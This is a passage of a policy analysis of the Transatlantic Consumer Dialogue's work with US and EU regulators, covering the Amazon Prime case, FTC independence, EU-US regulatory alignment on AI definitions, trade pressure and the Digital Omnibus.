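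The clearest record of Myrstad speaking to US officials is from the FTC's workshop on dark patterns on 29 April 2021, which acting chair Rebecca Kelly Slaughter opened. The agenda lists him with three American academics on a panel about the effects of dark patterns on consumers. He appeared for the Norwegian Consumer Council, not TACD. In September 2022 the FTC published a staff report that grew out of the workshop and covered subscriptions, cookie banners and children's apps. Myrstad was one of more than twenty speakers, so the report can't be credited to him, but he presented his evidence directly to the agency while it was investigating Amazon.

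His part in the network's other contacts is harder to establish. When the FTC was considering new privacy rules, TACD joined the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group, in urging it to act against commercial surveillance. TACD names the organisations behind the submission but not the people who worked on it. On 11 March 2024 the network held an online discussion of advertising technology and AI with Aaron Alva, a technologist at the FTC. Schroeder moderated. Myrstad was not among the speakers, but Norway's data protection authority was represented. It had fined the dating app Grindr after the Norwegian Consumer Council complained in 2020 about how the app shared users' data with advertisers.

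In June 2024 TACD held a roundtable on AI in Washington, where it discussed privacy, bias and energy use with policymakers, academics and other groups. It also briefed more than 40 people on digital trade and sustainability, not AI, at an event for congressional staff. European groups explained recent EU digital and competition laws, and the staffers asked technical questions. TACD's activity report does not say whether Myrstad attended either event, and it does not link the briefing to any bill. A year earlier he had co-signed the letter to President Biden on generative AI.

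### The click-to-cancel rule

In the same activity report, TACD lists a second result of the Amazon complaint, the "click-to-cancel" rule that the FTC adopted in October 2024. The rule would have required businesses in general to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining. TACD wrote that the FTC adopted it "as a result of" its members' research. That overstates their role, because the FTC had started reviewing its old subscription rule in 2019, before the Norwegian test.

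The rule also no longer counts as a policy result, because a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The FTC had not restored it when Amazon settled that September. Myrstad responded to the settlement by calling for new FTC regulations and for similar rules in the EU's Digital Fairness Act.

Lawyers at Proskauer think the loss of the rule made little practical difference because the FTC got most of what it wanted from Amazon under existing law. They are right about Amazon, but the settlement binds no other company, and no jury decided whether three extra confirmation pages are lawful. If another company copied Prime's 2020 cancellation process, the FTC would have to argue the same question again.

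### The FTC's independence

Any future case of this kind also depends on who runs the FTC. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed commissioners Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya without giving any of the reasons the law allowed, such as neglect of duty. On 19 March TACD published a response headed "illegal dismissal". This was a reasonable reading of the law at the time, because a 1935 Supreme Court decision protected commissioners from removal at will. A district court later ruled that Slaughter could return to work but dismissed Bedoya's claims because he had resigned (Mayer Brown, 2026).

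On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three and held that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). Slaughter's dismissal was therefore lawful, and a president can now remove any commissioner without giving a reason.

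Ten days later Myrstad and Weinstock, as co-chairs of TACD's Steering Committee, wrote to Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection. In the letter, TACD (2026) asked the European Commission to reassess the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data from the EU to the United States, and to withdraw its approval if US oversight was not independent enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, raised the same issue on 31 July. The EDPB (2026) noted that the Commission had explicitly relied on the US commissioners' protection from dismissal when it approved the framework.

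As the digital committee's US co-chair, Maria Villegas Bravo said in TACD's *Can the FTC still enforce the EU-US data transfer agreement?* that the damage had begun before the ruling. She said the FTC had given low priority to key investigations of data abuses and signalled a retreat from regulating AI. The Amazon settlement is a partial counterexample. Three Democratic commissioners had approved the lawsuit, and three Republicans approved the settlement six months after Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya. But those Republicans inherited a case that was about to go to trial. Opening a similar case today, against a company the president wanted to protect, would be a much harder test for the FTC.

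American groups can also take European evidence to state attorneys general, who enforce their own states' consumer laws. The president cannot dismiss them. Seventeen of them joined the FTC in filing a separate competition lawsuit against Amazon in September 2023.

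## Which EU and US rules should align, and how

Each group that complained about Amazon Prime could ask its own authorities to apply their own law, so the groups did not need common transatlantic rules. TACD wants more cases to work like this. It is much more wary when trade officials offer to bring the rules closer together, although people use the word "alignment" for both approaches.

### Three meanings of alignment

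Alignment can mean equally strong protection, so that a consumer in Ohio is as safe as one in Spain even if the laws are worded differently. TACD supports this and addressed its 2023 AI priorities to lawmakers on both continents. During the TTIP negotiations, one of its members, the Consumer Federation of America (2014), asked for "stronger privacy rights on both sides of the Atlantic" instead of a deal that let personal data flow without adequate limits.

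Alignment can also mean that regulators work together while each side keeps its own laws, which TACD supports too. In December 2021, TACD proposed an agreement that would let the FTC and the EU's Consumer Protection Cooperation network, which links national consumer authorities, exchange information and investigate on each other's behalf. If a US company misled customers in France, for example, the French authority could ask the FTC to obtain documents from the company's headquarters. TACD also wanted competition authorities to coordinate their cases and form a joint working group on digital mergers. The FTC later opened an informal dialogue with the European Commission, a looser version of the same idea.

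TACD opposes letting trade negotiators agree on common definitions or mutual recognition of rules. Under mutual recognition, a company that meets the rules on one side of the Atlantic can sell on the other without meeting the rules there. In the 2021 paper, TACD recalled that during the TTIP negotiations it had rejected mandatory "harmonization" and "mutual recognition" and had asked for voluntary cooperation that would not cap present or future protection.

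TACD does not always keep to this division. In February 2025 it suggested aligning EU and US customs controls and taxes on products, which is closer to common rules than to cooperation. It expected this to help keep dangerous goods out. TACD therefore seems to object more to processes that could lower protection than to similar rules themselves.

### The argument behind the position

No single TACD paper sets out the whole argument, but it has four premises:

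1. The same companies serve both markets.
2. Harms and evidence cross borders.
3. Cooperation helps consumers if it raises protection and leaves each side free to go further.
4. Trade bodies lack democratic scrutiny and treat differing rules as barriers, so common rules made there may sink to the weaker side's level.

There is good evidence that the EU and US are dealing with the same companies and harms. Scott (2026) points out in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* that Meta's social media settlement in California mirrors the European Commission's findings against Meta and TikTok. Competition officials on both sides have also won similar cases over Google's app store. Closer cooperation would be useful but isn't always necessary, since these authorities reached similar results even though Scott judges that political distrust currently rules it out.

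The premise about cooperation is hard to dispute, because it covers only cooperation that raises protection. But when officials start cooperating, they can't always know whether it will raise protection. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about trade bodies.

In slides he presented for TACD at the European Parliament in June 2015, Myrstad cited a survey in which 91% of Americans agreed that consumers had lost control of how companies collect and use their information. He wanted the EU to finish reforming its own data protection law before negotiating on data flows. He also wanted any trade deal either to state that EU data rules apply to everything offered to EU consumers or to contain explicit exceptions for data protection. This position is a little more flexible than keeping data out of trade deals altogether.

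He also argued that Safe Harbour had failed to protect Europeans. This arrangement let US companies receive personal data from the EU if they declared that they followed certain privacy principles. In 2014 a US group filed a complaint accusing 30 companies, mainly data brokers, of breaking their promises. The EU's Court of Justice struck Safe Harbour down in October 2015, four months after Myrstad spoke.

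Safe Harbour is a good example of accepting another country's protection too easily, but the Commission had approved it under EU data protection law rather than through a trade agreement, which is partly why a court could invalidate it. If TTIP had contained the same promise, the EU might have had to choose between following the ruling and meeting its treaty obligations.

In Truthout's *Statement by 170 Civil Society Organizations on Regulatory Cooperation*, other campaigners objected to a leaked TTIP proposal from the Commission. They feared that unelected officials could weaken or stop a regulation before any parliament had a say.

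### The AI roadmap and the meaning of "bias"

AI raised the same worry. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S.-EU Collaboration on Trade Issues Has Yet to Yield Substantial Deliverables*, the goals of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) included avoiding unnecessary technical barriers to trade and, "where possible", regulatory convergence. On 1 December 2022, officials published the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*. They planned to agree on shared terms such as "risk", "harm", "safety" and "bias", to cooperate on technical standards and measurement tools, and to track the risks of AI.

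BEUC and TACD responded in February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act and Congress was considering a privacy bill that covered algorithms. They warned in BEUC's *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU’s artificial intelligence regulation* (2023) that joint definitions could pre-empt lawmakers. For example, if the TTC defined bias too narrowly, the definition might leave out some kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. They also complained that officials had not consulted most consumer groups.

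Suppose the TTC's experts had defined bias as a difference in error rates between men and women or between ethnic groups. According to the roadmap, the shared terms were meant to help people write technical standards, so a European standards body might have copied the definition. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. A lender could then test its credit-scoring system for those two differences and pass, even if the system wrongly refused disabled applicants because of gaps in their work history. A regulator could still act, but it would have to overcome the presumption. If Congress later chose a broader definition, companies could complain that it departed from an agreed transatlantic standard.

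This also explains why the two groups thought alignment could reduce protection on both sides. The EU was planning binding duties for high-risk AI, while the main US framework, from NIST, was voluntary. A compromise would probably have been weaker than the EU's plan. Americans had less protection to lose, but a fixed definition could have made it harder to pass a stronger law later.

BEUC and TACD also objected to the roadmap's use of World Trade Organization (WTO) principles on technical barriers. Those principles require governments to avoid "unnecessary obstacles to trade", and governments have often struggled to prove that a rule is necessary.

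The groups liked parts of the plan, including the idea of tracking AI risks, and they encouraged the TTC to promote shared principles such as human oversight and non-discrimination. Goyens, still head of BEUC and co-chair of TACD, wanted officials to work on giving regulators and civil society access to algorithms and source code. BEUC quoted her, not Myrstad, when it announced the response.

The officials had offered some reassurance by writing that their choice of measurement tools "does not constrain or prejudge" either side's regulation, but this covered the shared collection of tools, not the definitions. The groups themselves gave a better answer to their concern when they noted that only the Court of Justice can decide what a term in EU legislation means. A TTC glossary could not change the AI Act directly, so the real risk lay in the technical standards.

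Nobody can yet tell whether that risk was serious. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* added 13 terms to the experts' glossary and amended 24. The final AI Act defines "risk" but not "bias", which leaves much for the standards to define. The standards bodies missed both of the European Commission's deadlines for the standards on high-risk AI, in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

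Myrstad and Schroeder signed a narrower version of the warning in a June 2023 letter to President Biden. In it, TACD asked that the TTC not undermine binding standards "once binding standards are in place". That would protect laws only once they were finished, whereas BEUC and TACD had also wanted to protect laws that Congress and the EU had not yet passed.

### The case for common standards

Business groups liked what the TTC was doing. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, published *The Trade and Technology Council's sixth ministerial meeting* (2024), which listed the AI glossary among the key initiatives the two sides had delivered. The commercial argument for alignment is that a company that has to test one product by two incompatible methods pays for testing twice, and a small company may decide to stay out of the second market.

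*The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, a Brookings paper written before the EU finished the AI Act, argues that broadly aligned approaches to AI risk would make trade easier, improve oversight and allow wider cooperation. Consumer groups should take this argument more seriously. Oversight could improve because regulators who measure bias in the same way can compare results and reuse each other's tests. Sharing some definitions would also make it easier for the FTC and European authorities to investigate on each other's behalf, as TACD wants.

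Many of Brookings' recommendations would suit TACD, including exchanges between regulators and joint research on online platforms. But the two organizations differ on how far the EU should adapt its laws. Brookings wanted the EU to apply the AI Act more flexibly to different sectors, partly to make cooperation with the United States possible.

This case is weakest in assuming that both sides would change their rules. Brookings also asked the United States to carry out its agencies' plans for regulating AI and to create a legal framework for platforms, but it reported that only five of 41 major agencies had written the required plan. With so few American rules to align with, common rules would mostly have required concessions from the EU. Shared vocabulary alone would not save companies much while one side required an assessment and the other only recommended it.

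TACD's evidence about trade bodies is weak. Its papers on the TTC warn of what the council might do but name no law it weakened. The TTC may have been too ineffective to do much harm. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, found that the council had greatly improved the exchange of information but achieved little else. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* credited it with rebuilding trust between senior officials.

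The TTC's ministers last met in April 2024. In March 2025 PISM predicted that the council would most likely lapse without anyone formally abolishing it, and it appears to have done so. Talks continue through ordinary trade channels. On 30 November 2026 EU ministers discussed transatlantic trade by video with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

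Consumer groups also lost a place to speak, which the TTC had given them despite its faults. At the TTC's January 2024 meeting in Washington, TACD had organised a session on how long products last and whether people can repair them.

### Data flows and source code at the WTO

TACD had more success against a different set of trade rules. A group of WTO members was negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce, and the United States had supported proposals to protect cross-border data flows and stop governments from demanding companies' source code. The United States withdrew that support in October 2023.

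The source code proposal mattered for AI because an auditor or regulator may need to examine a system's code to find out why it treats people differently. TACD had warned in 2021 that rules against forced technology transfer should not block these checks. How much a ban would hinder such checks depends on its exceptions. The US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada contains a similar ban but lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation or inspection.

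TACD says in its activity report that it "successfully influenced" the US withdrawal. The withdrawal matches what TACD had asked for, but US trade officials explained it as a way to leave room for domestic debate about data and source code. American unions and members of Congress had also criticised the proposals, and the activity report contains no evidence that would separate TACD's influence from theirs.

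TACD makes a stronger claim about the US government's 2024 annual report on foreign trade barriers. It calls the US Trade Representative's office's decision to leave out the GDPR and the Digital Services Act "a direct outcome" of its efforts. Again, it offers no supporting evidence. A delegation met Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, at BEUC's office in Brussels early that year. TACD's caption to a photograph of the meeting names people from BEUC and from German, Belgian and Austrian groups, but not Myrstad.

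The change did not last. On 3 April 2025, TACD condemned the new US administration for listing EU digital and privacy laws as trade barriers (TACD 2025).

### Tariffs as pressure on EU law

By February 2025, President Trump was using tariffs to pressure the EU over its digital laws. In a statement that month, TACD asked him to stop and asked the EU to keep enforcing its rules, though it said tariffs could be useful against unfair practices. TACD also said that EU digital laws do not target American companies. That is true of their wording, but most of the "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act are American, so US companies bear most of the burden.

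In July 2025, TACD (2025) responded to reports that the US government wanted the EU to pause enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Neither side had published its offers. TACD asked both to do so and warned that the worst concessions would probably be informal ones that never appeared in the text.

In the framework of the deal, published on 21 August, the EU promised that its law on companies' human rights and environmental duties would not "pose undue restrictions on transatlantic trade", as Human Rights Watch's *EU-US Trade Deal Threatens EU Corporate Accountability Law* (2025) reported. This concession is the best evidence for TACD's premise that trade talks can affect domestic law, although it does not concern a digital law.

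In *The U.S. forcing the EU to accept a so-called deal* (2025), TACD applauded the EU for resisting the worst US demands on digital rules "thus far". TACD expected more such demands, and about two weeks after the framework appeared, the US government threatened new tariffs over an EU fine against Google. The EU still adopted the regulations needed to meet its tariff commitments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026).

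All this pressure came from the White House, not from the joint council negotiating common definitions. TACD was right that trade power could threaten consumer law, but the council it had worried about for years proved much less dangerous than the president's use of tariffs.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's own lawmakers may change its rules more than American pressure has. On 14 November 2025, five days before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, TACD warned in *Streamlining or deregulation?* that the EU might narrow the definition of personal data and let companies track people through cookies or train AI on their personal data without their consent. TACD called on the Commission to halt any revision that would weaken core digital laws and to improve enforcement instead.

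Myrstad posted about the statement on the social network Mastodon the same day, copying its opening lines and listing its four demands (finnmyrstad, 2025).

Schroeder developed the argument in July 2026 in TACD's *If EU digital rules are weakened, consumers will pay the price*. She accepted that rules should be clear and that removing overlap can be reasonable. But if a rule is a burden only because it stops a company from exploiting people, she wrote, it is a safeguard and not red tape. Her test does not settle the harder cases, where a rule protects people a little but requires a lot of paperwork. She was more convincing when she argued that weakening a law won't speed up regulators who are already too slow to apply it. She also thought that American companies would gain more from weaker rules than small European companies would.

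The Commission's supporters can point to the about €5 billion that businesses are expected to save by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The EU has since split the package, and the part on AI is already law. Parliament approved it in June 2026, and the member states gave final approval later that month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law postponed the duties for credit scoring, and it delayed those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

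The part on data is still under negotiation. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and TACD's three fears have fared differently:

- **Personal data:** the member states would keep the GDPR's current definition, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).
- **Cookies:** they would drop the consent requirement in more situations, such as measuring a website's audience, but would not abolish it.
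- **AI training:** they would make it easier to use personal data, including some sensitive data under added safeguards.

Both sides criticised the result. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), concluded that the changes would often weaken privacy. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states were retreating from simplification.

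The Omnibus is awkward for TACD. Elected governments and the European Parliament are deciding these questions at home, as TACD asked in 2023, but domestic lawmaking has not guaranteed strong protection, though it did give opponents a chance to save the definition of personal data. Talks on a final text cannot start until Parliament agrees on its own position, and its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).
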